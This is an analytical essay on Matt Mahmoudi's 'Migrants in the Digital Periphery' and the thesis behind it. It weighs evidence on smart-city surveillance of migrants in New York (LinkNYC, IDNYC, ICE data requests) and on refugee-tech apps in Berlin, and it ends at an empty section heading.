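# Matt Mahmoudi's "Migrants in the Digital Periphery": smart cities and the control of migrants

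## The book, its fieldwork and the idea of a digital periphery

*Migrants in the Digital Periphery* is a book by the social scientist Matt Mahmoudi, published by University of California Press in February 2025. It is about refugees and other migrants in smart cities, where governments run services through networked devices and the data they gather. Examples include identity cards with chips, public Wi-Fi kiosks and online applications for housing. People without papers could once live largely unnoticed in a big city, close to relatives and others from home. Mahmoudi argues that this refuge is shrinking because cities that hire technology companies to build their services also let border enforcement in. The book applies this argument to New York and Berlin, two cities with a reputation for welcoming newcomers, and ends by arguing for refusing the technology.

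Mahmoudi is an assistant professor of digital humanities at Cambridge and has led Amnesty International's research on biometrics, the technology that identifies people by their faces, fingerprints or irises. Mahmoudi was also lead author of Amnesty's *Automated Apartheid*, a report on surveillance in the occupied Palestinian territory, according to Just Security's author page *Matt Mahmoudi*. The book began as Mahmoudi's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Race & Mobility in the Digital Periphery* (2020). According to the university's profile *Dr Matthew Mahmoudi, CDH*, Mahmoudi wrote the thesis as the first holder of a studentship in memory of Jo Cox, the British MP whom a far-right activist killed in 2016.

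The book has three parts. Part one sets out the theory of race, borders and capital. Part two opens with the history of immigration in the two cities, then gives each city a chapter. Part three, "Machine-Breaking, Neo-Luddism, and Fugitivity", is about resistance. Four of the six numbered chapters, including both city studies, have almost the same titles as chapters of the thesis, which is free to read in full, unlike the book. The thesis is therefore a fair guide to the book's evidence, but an imperfect one to its argument, because the two are four years apart and the book's first chapter, "Racism Is a Feature (Not a Bug)", roughly replaces the thesis's literature review.

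### The fieldwork

Mahmoudi's evidence comes from ethnography, in which a researcher spends months among the people under study, joins in their work and records what happens. According to the thesis, Mahmoudi worked inside CAMBA, a resettlement and economic development organisation in Flatbush, Brooklyn, from August 2018 to January 2019. Mahmoudi helped caseworkers and compiled a guide to informal and community housing. At the time, CAMBA aimed to make refugees self-sufficient within six months and hoped that technology might help. Mahmoudi also held 30 semi-structured interviews, which start from prepared questions but can depart from them. The interviewees came from immigrants' rights organisations (Mahmoudi counts six but names seven), technology firms such as Google's sister company Intersection, and the Mayor's Office for Immigrant Affairs.

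Refugio and Techfugees hosted Mahmoudi in Berlin from February to June 2019. Refugio is a housing collective where people from Sudan, Somalia, Syria, Afghanistan and elsewhere live on the upper floors, and a ground-floor café and event space helps cover the costs. Techfugees mobilises the technology industry to build things for refugees. Its Berlin chapter took Mahmoudi on as an in-house researcher in return for advice. The 27 Berlin interviews covered ten projects that made apps and online services for refugees, along with a handful of research and legal organisations.

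Mahmoudi chose New York and Berlin mainly because both attract many migrants and a lot of technology investment. The thesis lists New York among 20 cities with more than a million foreign-born residents and puts investment in its start-ups at $4.2 billion in late 2017. By the thesis's figures, Germany received 35.2% of Europe's asylum applications in 2015, and its start-ups drew €4.3 billion in 2017. Mahmoudi also wanted a contrast in how the state deals with the industry. New York's authorities work closely with technology companies and gain surveillance powers by doing so, whereas in Berlin the state mostly stayed in the background as a possible funder and let app makers experiment.

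That contrast is useful, but the two cities also differ in immigration law, housing, the origins of the people who arrive and how much those people have to fear from a raid. Mahmoudi did not study a third city that received many migrants but made little use of digital technology. The fieldwork therefore cannot separate the technology's effects on migrants from those that hostile immigration policy would have had anyway.

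Months inside a resettlement office can show how people live with these systems. Suppose a man in Flatbush will not connect to public Wi-Fi because he thinks that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports migrants, might be watching. An ethnographer can record the fear, find out where it came from and follow what the man does instead. Fifty-seven interviews cannot show how many of his neighbours share the fear, and no number of interviews with migrants could establish whether ICE is watching. Mahmoudi accepts the second limit in the thesis, disclaiming any serious attempt to describe the systems' inner technical workings and looking for their truth in how people experience them. Mahmoudi also lists the interviews by organisation without saying how many of the people interviewed were migrants and how many were staff, officials or founders, and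 does not discuss this gap.

Mahmoudi acknowledges a personal stake. The thesis describes a childhood in Denmark as the son of Iranian refugees, whose father, a former maths teacher, worked in pizza shops and drove a cab after repeated job rejections. It includes a page-long account of passport control at Copenhagen Airport, where Mahmoudi rehearses a defence to an unknown offence until the officer says "welcome home". Mahmoudi also lists what separates researcher from participants: a post at a rich university, gender, a lighter complexion and having business in an airport. To guard against misreading, Mahmoudi discussed emerging findings with local facilitators whom the communities already trusted. Mahmoudi acknowledges that interpreting the material jointly with participants would have been better, but time and money ran out.

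Mahmoudi goes further and calls the writing an act of advocacy. By the time of submission, Mahmoudi was already working for Amnesty and taking part in No Tech For Tyrants, a campaign against universities' ties to technology companies that serve immigration enforcement. This doesn't make the observations wrong, but it suggests giving the most weight to what the founders and city officials, who had the opposite interest, conceded in their interviews.

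### Racial capitalism and techno-solutionism

Mahmoudi's theory relies heavily on two borrowed ideas. One is racial capitalism, the thesis that capitalism grew out of racial hierarchy and continues to depend on it. Cedric Robinson, the theorist of Black radical politics with whom the term is associated, argued in 1983 that long before capitalism, Europeans were already ranking one another by language, region and descent, and putting the lower ranks to forced labour. In his view, capitalism kept and refined these distinctions because it is easier to take land and labour from people whom everyone has learned to regard as lesser. He was disputing the Marxist account, on which the revolution from feudalism to capitalism should have ended such distinctions.

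Writers in this tradition disagree about the order of events. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, whom Mahmoudi also uses heavily, dated racial classification to the conquest of the Americas, when Europeans needed to justify expropriation. Mahmoudi sides with Robinson, who held that ranking by race is older than capitalism and built into its foundations. If so, we should expect each new industry to take it up again, even if its engineers don't intend to. This is a reason to look for racial sorting in a city's Wi-Fi network, but it isn't evidence of any, and much of the theory in the thesis reads as though the history had already settled the matter.

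The other idea is techno-solutionism, the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for the belief that complex social problems have technological solutions. Mahmoudi's main example is a 2016 report in which UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, wrote, "The digital revolution is transforming the world but refugees are being left behind". UNHCR added that poor connectivity keeps refugees from organising themselves and becoming self-reliant. In Mahmoudi's view, this turned a political problem into a technical one. Refugees lack self-reliance mainly because states keep them in camps, refuse them work permits or leave their claims undecided, and better connectivity would not change that. Mahmoudi argues that by presenting the problem as one of connectivity, UNHCR gave technology companies a licence to step in.

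The criticism is partly fair. A family that cannot call relatives or look up an asylum deadline is worse off, and Mahmoudi grants in the same passage that digital technology brings displaced people many benefits. One can acknowledge this without sharing Morozov's belief. The language about self-reliance does come close to that belief, because it presents a missing connection as the obstacle without mentioning the governments that put up the other obstacles.

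### How the digital periphery works

The word "periphery" comes from theorists of the world economy such as Samir Amin and Immanuel Wallerstein, who used it for poor countries whose labour and raw materials enrich a wealthy core. Mahmoudi's digital periphery is the condition in which digital systems mark migrants out, confine them and draw value from them. It isn't tied to one location, so a Syrian in a Jordanian camp can share it with an undocumented cleaner in Brooklyn. Mahmoudi uses the term loosely. In the thesis it is sometimes a place, sometimes an enclosure and sometimes an analytical tool for scholars. On a University of Cambridge research page, Mahmoudi applies it to the people themselves, as the "test population" that helps technology corporations win city contracts.

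The thesis starts with categorisation, the sorting of people into groups such as "refugee" or "undocumented" that then determine how others treat them. It traces the practice through medieval folklore about Jewish bodies, missionary photography and the British census in India, which is the most relevant of the three to a study of databases. Officials there counted fields, castes and tribes in enormous detail. Mahmoudi draws on the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who argued that many of the numbers meant little, but that the counting gave the British a feeling of control and made the colony dependent on whoever did it. Mahmoudi distrusts today's legal categories for similar reasons and uses "refugee" and "migrant" descriptively, for anyone driven to move by persecution, hunger or climate change.

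Dropping the legal sense makes it harder to see that sorting people can also give them rights. The thesis itself notes that people who flee but stay inside their own country often have the same reasons as refugees, but lack the protection of the 1951 Refugee Convention because they have not crossed a border. Their problem is being left out of a legal category. Mahmoudi's scheme deals much more with how sorting takes rights away than with how it grants them.

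Following the geographer Martina Tazzioli, Mahmoudi uses "containment" to cover legal limbo and forced movement as well as physical confinement. After the EU and Turkey agreed in 2016 to limit crossings, authorities held migrants on Greek islands to keep them from reaching Athens. Tazzioli found that authorities elsewhere transferred people so often that they could not settle anywhere. Containment also includes withholding or scrambling information about the immigration process. If both stopping people and moving them count, it is unclear what would not. The best answer available from the thesis is that containment depends on who decides, so people are not contained if they can choose where and when to go and can find out what will follow from that choice.

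Mahmoudi calls the tools that carry out both operations information control technologies, and divides them by the direction in which information flows. Some, such as UNHCR's registration software ProGres, collect it from migrants. ProGres grew out of unpaid work by Microsoft employees during the Kosovo crisis of 1999, and by 2004 UNHCR staff around the world were learning to use it. Other tools give information to migrants, such as refugee.info, an app from the International Rescue Committee and Mercy Corps that publishes practical advice in several languages. Its makers put its reach at 1.5 million people, but Mahmoudi points out that they extrapolated this figure from followers on Facebook. Many tools do both. A free Wi-Fi hotspot on a migration route, for example, lets people look things up and records information about them as they do.

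This distinction works as long as the class has limits. Mahmoudi nearly removes them in the thesis's conclusion by writing that most if not all networked consumer technologies belong to the class. If the same term covers a refugee database, a dating app and a digital spirit level, it can no longer be used to explain what is special about the database.

Mahmoudi then describes three ways the digital periphery operates. The first, techno-development, is the use of aid as a reason to test products. A company presents a group of people as needy and backward, offers them a tool, and gets data for its next product and money from the philanthropists, investors and governments who wanted to help. The tool need not succeed. Mahmoudi cites the development scholar Adam Fejerskov, who observed that funders of technology trials in poor countries expect many trials to fail and regard the failures as data.

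Techno-space is a digital enclosure laid over a physical place. The street or camp looks the same as before, but different rules now apply to anyone who moves through it without the right registration or with the wrong kind of record. Techno-government, finally, is the sharing of control between states and companies. Governments rely on the companies' systems to identify and manage migrants, migrants depend on the same systems for basic goods, and the companies gain an unelected role in governing.

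The boundaries between the three are not sharp. *Matt Mahmoudi, Migrants in the Digital Periphery* (Rabahi, 2025), a review, describes the book's version and places the companies' growing role in city government under techno-space, along with experiments in recognising race, gender and emotion. The thesis discusses that role mainly under techno-government. The three probably work better as questions about any given system (who profits from the need, what happens to the place, who ends up in charge) than as separate categories.

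### Iris scans in the camps

Refugee camps adopted digital systems before most cities did, and the thesis treats them as part of the same periphery. UNHCR has used biometrics since at least 2001, when the Dutch government and a contractor linked its registration databases to digital fingerprinting. In an early case, the agency made iris registration compulsory for Afghans returning home. By 2010 biometric registration was standard practice across its operations, and by 2013 the agency had gathered a million fingerprints and 500,000 iris records. At the time of the thesis, it used a system that it had developed with the consulting firm Accenture and tried first in Malawi, then in Chad and Thailand.

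UNHCR digitises an image of each refugee's eye and a set of fingerprints and stores them with the person's file. When the refugee later comes for help, a new scan has to match the old one. UNHCR says the match proves entitlement and prevents anyone from collecting more than their share. This is a serious reason when the budget is fixed, because double claims leave less for other households. Mahmoudi reports this reason but gives no figures on how common double claims were or how far the scans reduced them, so a reader cannot judge from the thesis whether the gain justified the intrusion.

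Payment came later, in 2016, when the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, brought iris scanners into Za'atari, a camp for Syrians in Jordan. The system, EyePay, is made by the company IrisGuard. Refugees scan an eye to spend their aid balance, so they don't need to carry a card or cash that could be lost or stolen. The scan lets the WFP tie each payment to a registered person, and IrisGuard gets a large client and a working site where it can demonstrate its product.

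In Mahmoudi's scheme, registration categorises people by turning each into what UNHCR calls a "person of concern", with a record that decides what help is due. The payment system contains them to the extent that the money works only where there is a scanner. The thesis supports this claim about containment partly by analogy with Tazzioli's research on cash programmes in Greece, where asylum seekers received support only if they accepted the accommodation that UNHCR or the Greek authorities provided. Tazzioli concluded that this kind of aid did not bring the greater independence its promoters promised, and in effect cut off the small sums that might have paid for a journey onwards. Mahmoudi does not establish whether Syrians in Za'atari faced the same constraints.

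Techno-development fits the registration system rather well, because the system was first tested among refugees in Malawi, who were in no position to refuse. It fits EyePay less well on the evidence given. Mahmoudi does not document that IrisGuard reused the scans to improve its products, so the claim about extracting data remains a suspicion. Techno-space is easy to see in a camp where people must be checked against a database to get groceries. The thesis describes biometric identity schemes in general this way: "in exchange for your daily bread, you must make yourself fully known to authority". The clearest sign of techno-government is that the Kenyan government eventually integrated the tools that UNHCR and Accenture had built, so information that people gave in order to eat can end up available to a state that also decides whether they may stay.

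Mahmoudi did no fieldwork in Za'atari and takes most of these facts from a 2018 volume edited by the information scholar Carleen Maitland. They show that refugees are poorly placed to refuse the scanners. A New Yorker who dislikes a public Wi-Fi kiosk can walk past it, while a refugee who dislikes the scanner has to weigh that against the need for food. The facts do not show that anyone designed the scanners with race in mind, or that they harmed a particular refugee. The thesis points out that people in flight have sometimes survived by shedding or concealing an identity, and a biometric record makes that far harder, whoever later holds it, because a person cannot discard an iris like a paper card.

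The thesis describes these systems as they were in 2020. It named Palantir, the data company whose software ICE has used to find and detain undocumented people, among the UN agencies' partners in food distribution. In August 2026, Kimery's *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* reported that the WFP was preparing to renew its agreement with Palantir, although a UN audit had raised concerns about privacy and about how the agency governs identity data. The audit does not show how people in Za'atari pay for food today. The WFP had also not settled on an exit strategy, so it may be unable to leave Palantir even if it wants to. Mahmoudi's scheme focuses on the refugees and hardly considers this kind of dependence.

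## New York: a sanctuary city whose digital services frighten migrants

A sanctuary city limits how much its employees help the federal government deport people. It can tell its police not to hold people for ICE and its offices not to pass on what residents tell them, but it cannot keep federal agents off its streets or give anyone legal status. Grench (2026), in *Mamdani Promised to Protect Immigrant Data. Will it Be Enough?*, traces New York's sanctuary policies to Ed Koch, mayor from 1978 to 1989. Today the police and jails may hold someone for ICE only if ICE has a judge's warrant and the person either has been convicted of certain violent crimes or is on a terrorist watchlist. A 2017 city law also restricts how agencies share identifying information, but it makes exceptions for law enforcement and lets the city's chief privacy officer approve a disclosure as being in the city's best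 interests.

Mahmoudi argues that the city's technology undoes this promise. A digital antisanctuary is a city that promises migrants safety while its digital systems expose them, or seem to expose them, to immigration enforcement. By Rabahi's account, Mahmoudi writes on page 77 of the book that this adds to "anti-immigrant marginalization, violence, and precarity". According to the thesis, migrants stay away from services meant for them because of information panic, the fear of seeking or giving information that may reach immigration authorities. The thesis also describes how agencies such as ICE use the city's own systems to find people.

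Panic does harm even if ICE is not watching. But the definition of an antisanctuary includes systems that only seem to expose people, so rumour alone could turn a city into one. It matters, then, whether Mahmoudi shows that migrants feared surveillance, that ICE could get the data, or that ICE got the data and used it.

### How CAMBA lost its refugees

The digital services mattered more because help from resettlement agencies was disappearing. In January 2017 President Trump barred people from seven mostly Muslim countries for 90 days, suspended refugee resettlement for 120 days and cut the yearly refugee intake by more than half. Federal money for resettlement depends partly on how many refugees an agency has already placed. Anita, who led the caseworkers at CAMBA, told Mahmoudi that a national agency had to place 100 a year to qualify. The State Department also set housing standards that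 were close to impossible to meet at New York rents. CAMBA's national partner missed its target and lost funding, and on 12 December 2018 CAMBA learned that it could not resettle any refugees from 2019 onward.

The thesis calls this "targeted institutional dismantlement". Its figures do show that resettlement collapsed. The United States admitted 22,491 refugees in 2018, down from 69,886 in 2000, and the number of local resettlement organisations had fallen from about 300 to 175. The view that Washington meant to punish sanctuary cities in particular is mostly Anita's, and she had good reason to be angry. Kiosks and apps did not cause the collapse, but it bears on Mahmoudi's argument because people who can no longer get a caseworker have to rely more on whatever the city offers online.

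### Fear and avoidance

ICE was active in the city throughout the fieldwork. The thesis counts 343 raids between January and October 2018, more than one a day. Yunus, a CAMBA caseworker who had come from Rwanda as a refugee, believed ICE could not deport clients with pending cases, but said even they were afraid to give out information and preferred word of mouth. Alhasan, an organiser with a Darfuri association, worked for the transit authority but would not use its Wi-Fi, and connected only in the homes of family and friends. At a Harlem shelter for LGBTQ+ migrants, residents phoned service providers rather than deal with them online.

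People used substitutes for the city's digital services. Grisha, who worked with LGBTQ+ migrants from former Soviet countries, described "kitchen talk", named after the Soviet habit of discussing politics in the one room people believed was not bugged. In some neighbourhoods, Sudanese residents ran their own Wi-Fi network across several blocks. Others used WhatsApp groups or diaspora radio hotlines. These people were avoiding services where they did not know who was at the other end, but not technology or even large technology companies. WhatsApp belongs to Facebook, which the thesis lists among the companies with seats on the city's technology advisory board.

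Staying hidden had disadvantages for migrants. Majeed, an asylum seeker from Chad with no contacts in the city, found a place to live and later a job only because he met a Chadian taxi driver. Anneliese, who ran a support group at Human Rights First, said in August 2019 that people had become less eager to apply for asylum. This was a serious disadvantage because asylum is a route to legal status.

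Yunus said that some clients also feared that the government would class them as a "public charge", someone dependent on the state, and deport them, so they avoided benefits. Better privacy rules would not have eased this fear. Still, the thesis supports the claim about fear better than any other claim in the chapter. Nearly a dozen asylees described similar dilemmas, and staff at several organisations gave matching accounts of their clients.

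### LinkNYC

LinkNYC replaced the city's payphones with tall kiosks that display advertising and offer free Wi-Fi, phone calls, charging and a tablet for maps and city services. CityBridge owns and runs the network, and Intersection handled its delivery. In September 2018 the Mayor's Office for Immigrant Affairs began using the kiosks to tell immigrants about citizenship. CAMBA advertised on the kiosk outside its building, in an area that Anita said had Brooklyn's largest concentration of undocumented immigrants. She learned of the privacy concerns only afterwards.

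The privacy policy that Mahmoudi consulted lists the device's MAC address (an identifier for its network hardware), its IP address, browser, operating system and time zone. Users also give an email address, which nobody verifies. Each kiosk has a Bluetooth sensor and, by the thesis's count, three hidden cameras. Gothamist's *Yes, LinkNYC Kiosks Are Giant Data-Harvesting Surveillance Cameras, Obviously* quotes LinkNYC as saying there are two security cameras and that it keeps footage for at most seven days unless an incident requires keeping it longer. An Intersection employee told Mahmoudi that footage is kept for 60 days.

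After complaints from the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), the operator tightened its policy in 2017. NYCLU says the operator agreed not to store browsing history from personal devices, to delete most technical data 60 days after a user's last activity, and to disclose information only when the law requires it. Intersection's staff told Mahmoudi that they did not think anyone could identify a person from the remaining data, but an agency that already knew the identifier of someone's phone could ask where it had connected. NYCLU says an audit found that CityBridge had failed to anonymise these identifiers.

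The city had commissioned that audit from the consultancy KPMG in 2021. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Cover Letter to Release of Privacy Audit* reports that CityBridge had largely complied with its privacy terms, and that KPMG found no evidence that it shared personal information with law enforcement beyond what its contract allowed. The letter adds that the audit did not focus on how much data CityBridge collected, which was the migrants' concern.

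ICE could obtain the data with a subpoena, or from a police force or prosecutor that already had them. LinkNYC's *Law Enforcement and Government Data Requests* (2019) covers 2018, when most of the New York fieldwork took place. The operator received 26 valid requests that year and disclosed data in eight cases, each time the location of a kiosk from which someone had made a call. The recipients were two district attorneys' offices and a federal grand jury. The operator made another eight disclosures in 2019, one of them video, and six in 2024, two of them to the federal firearms agency. ICE does not appear among the recipients in any of the three years.

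These figures come from the operator and do not cover what the recipients did with the information. Mahmoudi also objects that the company's reporting leaves out requests to switch on cameras. A few months after Mahmoudi left New York, Intersection switched the cameras on to catch Juan Rodriguez, a homeless man whom it accused of smashing 42 screens in five days. The case shows that the kiosks can help the police find someone, but it did not involve immigration.

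Mahmoudi also mapped the kiosks against ICE raids, using public accounts collected by the Immigrant Defense Project and the Center for Constitutional Rights. On the map in the thesis, kiosks all but cover Manhattan, and in Brooklyn and Queens they form what Mahmoudi calls "datafied walls" around poorer neighbourhoods. Mahmoudi describes the map as representing "a fraction of immigrant fears", and it can support little more than that. It does not show that ICE used a kiosk in any raid, and the thesis does not measure whether raids happened closer to kiosks than we would expect given that both are more common where many people live. A proper test would compare neighbourhoods with similar numbers of undocumented residents but different numbers of kiosks.

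### IDNYC

IDNYC, the city's identity card, is open to residents aged ten and over whatever their immigration status. It gives people without other papers something to show the police, and it works at libraries, museums and some small banks. CAMBA sent all its clients to get one. Yunus and Grisha were unimpressed by the free museum entry, and Grisha told Mahmoudi that "when people have nothing to eat, they don't care about MoMA."

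The card's records reveal more than the kiosks' do. The city keeps each applicant's name, address, signature and photograph, according to Newsday's *NYC will not purge data on ID cardholders, official testifies*, and a spokeswoman for the mayor at the time said it would disclose them only if a judge ordered it. The city's Human Resources Administration holds the files, and its software compares each new applicant's photograph with earlier applicants' to catch people applying twice, so the city has a searchable collection of faces.

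At first the city also kept copies of the documents people used to apply, such as foreign passports. It stopped in December 2016, a month after Trump's election, and moved to destroy its copies. Two Republican state legislators sued to prevent this. Route Fifty's *N.Y.C. OK’d to Destroy Information on Undocumented Immigrants* (2017) reported that a judge ruled the state's freedom of information law did not require the city to keep them.

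NYC HRA's *New York City Identity Card Program Quarterly Report* (2026) states that IDNYC, the city's identity card programme, disclosed nothing about applicants to law enforcement between January and March 2026. It did disclose such information in at least one earlier quarter, though "law enforcement" does not necessarily mean ICE. According to WTTW's *Chicago to Stop Accepting Online Applications for Municipal IDs After ICE Subpoena*, immigration officials demanded records identifying applicants for Chicago's equivalent card, and the city clerk responded by suspending online applications.

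The thesis's most concrete case of harm is that of Pablo Villavicencio, an undocumented man who showed his IDNYC card at the gate of an army base in Brooklyn while delivering pizza in 2018. Security staff wanted a driver's licence, which he did not have, so they ran a background check and found a deportation order from 2010. They detained him, and he ended up in ICE custody. The city's files were not involved. Because the card mainly appeals to people without other identification, showing it can expose its holder even if the database behind it is secure.

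The following year the city proposed to add a chip that would let people pay with the card. The Mayor's Office for Immigrant Affairs defended the chip as a way to bring people without bank accounts into the financial system. At least 46 community, labour and civil rights organisations opposed it, warning that it would produce records of where cardholders travelled and what they bought. This seems to be Mahmoudi's strongest example, because the city would have created sensitive data it did not yet hold, and immigrants' advocates had asked for access to ordinary banks instead.

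Mahmoudi puts enrolment at over 1.3 million, and by March 2026 it had passed 1.9 million. That total includes citizens, and it cannot fall because it counts everyone who has ever held a card. The increase still suggests that the panic never became a general boycott.

### The Mayor's Office for Immigrant Affairs

The office promotes the kiosks and the card alongside translation, immigration advice and Housing Connect, an online lottery for subsidised flats. Housing Connect asks applicants about income and household size. It used to require a credit history and a social security or tax number, and later accepted 12 months of rental history instead. The city's housing department keeps the database, but applications also pass through a private marketing agent to the developer who owns the flats, so ICE could seek them from more than one organisation. The thesis reports no case in which ICE obtained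 them.

The bigger problem with Housing Connect was that it hardly ever led to a home. The thesis cites 87,000 applications for 104 flats in 2017, and Yunus knew of no CAMBA client who had moved into one through the lottery. The housing department told Mahmoudi that it accepted other kinds of proof from people without a formal rental history and sent "housing ambassadors" to help with applications. It stopped replying when he asked which income groups had received flats. Yunus complained that the city's online services gave information to people who needed rent money and childcare. This is a fair criticism of techno-solutionism, but it would also apply to information printed on paper.

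### Family Court and DACA

Mahmoudi relies heavily on David, a public defender in Brooklyn who represented parents accused of neglecting their children, for the claim that ICE obtained and used data. David told Mahmoudi of "a worry" that ICE might somehow use even the listing of a trial in the Family Court's calendar. He avoided asking clients for compromising information and advised some to plead to certain charges rather than leave a data trail. If parents were accepting findings of neglect for this reason, the fear alone was doing serious harm. But David did not say that ICE had used the calendar. Rabahi, summarizing the book in a review, writes that ICE monitors Family Court data to detain and deport families, but mentions no case or document that would explain this stronger claim.

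The other example is DACA, the Obama-era programme that postpones deportation for people who came to the country as children. Applicants told the federal government how they had arrived, and David said that this information was now putting them in danger. According to Rabahi, the book says that officials used it to deport people. Even if they did, the federal government had collected the data itself. Family Court is part of the state court system, so neither example shows that New York City's digital services leaked anything.

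The thesis says it is "unclear" whether the city's technology contractors share data with the federal government, but elsewhere says that law enforcement agencies including ICE "have been" weaponising the city's digital services. The evidence up to 2020 supports only the first statement.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

ICE has since become far more aggressive. The City of New York's *Executive Order 13 Audit* (2026), which Mayor Zohran Mamdani ordered in February 2026, counts 5,567 ICE arrests in the New York area between 20 January 2025 and 10 March 2026, 71% more than over the same number of days at the end of the Biden administration. The police received 99 requests to hold people for ICE in the 2024 fiscal year and 3,672 in the next. The NYPD's *Summary of Statistics on ICE Detainers* lists 9,645 requests for the year to June 2026, and the police honoured none of them.

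The audit confirms that city employees gave ICE information. The Correction Department, which runs the jails, had been sending ICE daily reports on the national origin of new detainees with convictions for serious crimes. Daly (2026), in *NYC audit finds daily Correction Department reports to ICE dating to 2015*, notes that the practice predated the first Trump administration. The audit found it lawful but unnecessary, and the city said it would stop. City investigators also found that a jail investigator had broken the law by helping federal agents track the release of a detainee, whom the agents then arrested. A police officer broke the law in a separate case.

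The welfare system may also have shared migrants' information. Grench reports testimony to the City Council that a Venezuelan mother who had asked shelter workers for family therapy was detained after the child welfare agency gave ICE her information. The city's technology office responded to Grench's questions by defending the city's privacy law in general terms. If the testimony is accurate, the case is much closer to what David feared than anything in the thesis.

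The federal agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has also agreed to share data with ICE. New York and 21 other states sued, and a judge limited the sharing but still allowed basic biographical, location and contact details of undocumented people. The states later alleged that the agency had exceeded those limits.

The clearest test of the city's promise involves a shelter for migrant men in the Bronx. *Court Orders NYC to Give Names of Shelter Residents to ICE* (De Avila, 2026) reports that ICE subpoenaed the names and birth dates of all the men living there in August 2025. The city refused, calling the request a fishing expedition. On 6 November 2026, federal judge Lewis Kaplan ordered it to give the records to a court-appointed official, who would pass on only those of residents with serious criminal histories. *ICE subpoena puts a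 spotlight on the last emergency migrant shelter* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that this group includes people charged with, but not necessarily convicted of, any of eight crimes, such as robbery or assault. The mayor's office said it was considering its next steps.

Weeks earlier, another federal judge had upheld the city's sanctuary laws. Those laws stop officials from volunteering information, but they cannot override a valid federal subpoena. The public could not easily have known how often this was happening. The NYC Mayor's Office of Immigrant Affairs' *Quarterly Report* lists no requests from immigration enforcement for July to September 2025, when ICE issued the subpoena, and mentions only one unexplained "other instance". The auditors have since told agencies to start reporting subpoenas.

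All this strengthens Mahmoudi's general warning that information people give to get help can later be used to deport them. It gives much less support to the claim about smart cities. ICE got what it wanted through a jail's reports, cooperative officers and a court order for a list of names, all of which would have worked in a city without kiosks. More than half the arrests the audit counted took place at immigration court, where the government had told people to appear. The audit found the required privacy terms in the technology contracts it checked, but it did not cover the office that oversees LinkNYC.

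The city argued that compiling the list of shelter residents would be too burdensome, but Kaplan ruled that it had not shown this. Digital records make that argument harder to defend, because they are easier to search. Elizabeth Daniel Vasquez, an expert on data leakage whom Grench interviewed, recommends destroying data, as the city did with the IDNYC documents. That works for copies of passports, which the city no longer needs once it has issued a card, but a shelter has to know who is living there.

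## Berlin: apps built in the name of refugees

Mahmoudi's criticism of Berlin is almost the opposite of the one about New York. Mahmoudi accepts that the city's apps for refugees do not necessarily help immigration enforcement, but objects that hardly any refugees seemed to want them. The abstract describes "a deluge of largely unused or distrusted" services for finding information, jobs and housing or for proving identity. In the chapter, Mahmoudi tries to explain how such projects could attract money and praise without users, and how this harmed refugees.

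In the summer of 2015 Germany decided to offer asylum to people fleeing the war in Syria, and more than 200,000 refugees arrived in October alone. Thousands of volunteers met them at stations with food and blankets. Germans called the mood *Willkommenskultur*, a culture of welcome. People who worked with computers used their skills to help, which led to refugee tech, the apps and online services that start-ups, charities and technology companies built for refugees.

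The Berlin research group betterplace lab kept a public list of these projects. According to its report *Refugee Tech* (2019), close to one new project a day appeared at the height of the surge. Mahmoudi, who helped update the list, counted at least 70 in Berlin, of which about 40 were left in spring 2019. He writes that launches tapered off in late 2016, after the EU-Turkey agreement had reduced arrivals and the media had lost interest. In the group's data, the slowdown came a little later. Projects kept starting throughout 2016, when 46 launched and 32 became inactive, and launches levelled off only in 2017.

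Mahmoudi argues that the field was kept going by what he calls digital refugeeness, an abstract image of the refugee as a needy user, which attracts money and attention whether or not refugees use the product. Nadim, a 28-year-old Syrian researcher who had worked on an earlier version of the list, gave him the imaginary example of a language school that teaches refugees with augmented-reality headsets. It sounds futuristic, so it gets funding and television coverage, and few people ask whether it works. Nadim said he had lost friends by asking. The book seems to keep this argument, since Rabahi quotes it as saying that the idea of refugees integrating through technology serves "to attract funding and claim political solidarity".

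### Techfugees and Jobs4Refugees

Techfugees comes closest to the description. Mike Butcher, a well-known figure in the start-up world, founded the network, and the thesis lists Google among its backers. It ran conferences and hackathons, where programmers build prototypes in a day or two, so it had no single product whose users anyone could count. Matteo, who led the Berlin chapter, told Mahmoudi that "refugee integration should be offered as a service". He wanted to form a syndicate of venture capitalists, introduce them to entrepreneurs, and "sandbox" different combinations of tools. He thought the approach would suit the government because it was apolitical and would not provoke the far-right AfD. Another member of the chapter complained that people in its WhatsApp group wanted to visit camps "to find needs for their solutions".

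Jobs4Refugees, a non-profit, had the more ordinary aim of finding refugees jobs. One of its founders told Mahmoudi that they put up signs in several languages near refugee camps in the city, registered about 200 people in two days and started cold-calling employers. Jobs4Refugees (2018) dates its founding to the end of 2015 and says it supported both refugees and employers through the whole hiring process. Donations and grants paid for the early work. By the time of the thesis, the non-profit had Facebook and Accenture as partners, and Salesforce supplied, free of charge, the software it used to communicate with clients. Mahmoudi could not find out what client data Salesforce could see.

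The founder said that the service started with a Facebook page "where we have 22,000 refugees". The International Rescue Committee repeated the figure as the number of refugees who received the service's job offers. It was the number of people who had liked the page, whatever their immigration status. When Mahmoudi asked what drew refugees to the service, the founder replied, "to be honest, I don't know". The team did place people in jobs, though the chapter gives no total, and no one had stayed in one of these jobs for longer than about six months.

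An experiment in Munich suggests that this kind of help can work. Battisti, Giesing and Laurentsyeva (2018), in *Can Job Search Assistance Improve the Labour Market Integration of Refugees?*, followed about 400 refugees who sought job advice from a small charity. Everyone got a German CV and basic information. For a randomly chosen half, the charity also looked for suitable vacancies and sent employers their CVs. A year later, employment in that half was 13 percentage points higher, mainly because of gains among people with little education or an uncertain right to stay. In the published version, however, Battisti and colleagues report no effect after six months and, for the whole sample, only a marginally significant one after twelve.

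The result shows that a matching service can help people whom employers would otherwise overlook, though the charity was not Jobs4Refugees and we don't know whether the jobs were good. The part that helped was somebody finding a vacancy and writing to the employer, which is roughly what Jobs4Refugees did before Salesforce got involved.

Jobs4Refugees outlasted the boom, and in May 2025 it was asking for donations to help four people find work or vocational training. By its own account, its appeal on the same site has raised about €65,000 from 475 donations, a modest sum for a business that supposedly depends on an image.

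### Integreat and Handbook Germany

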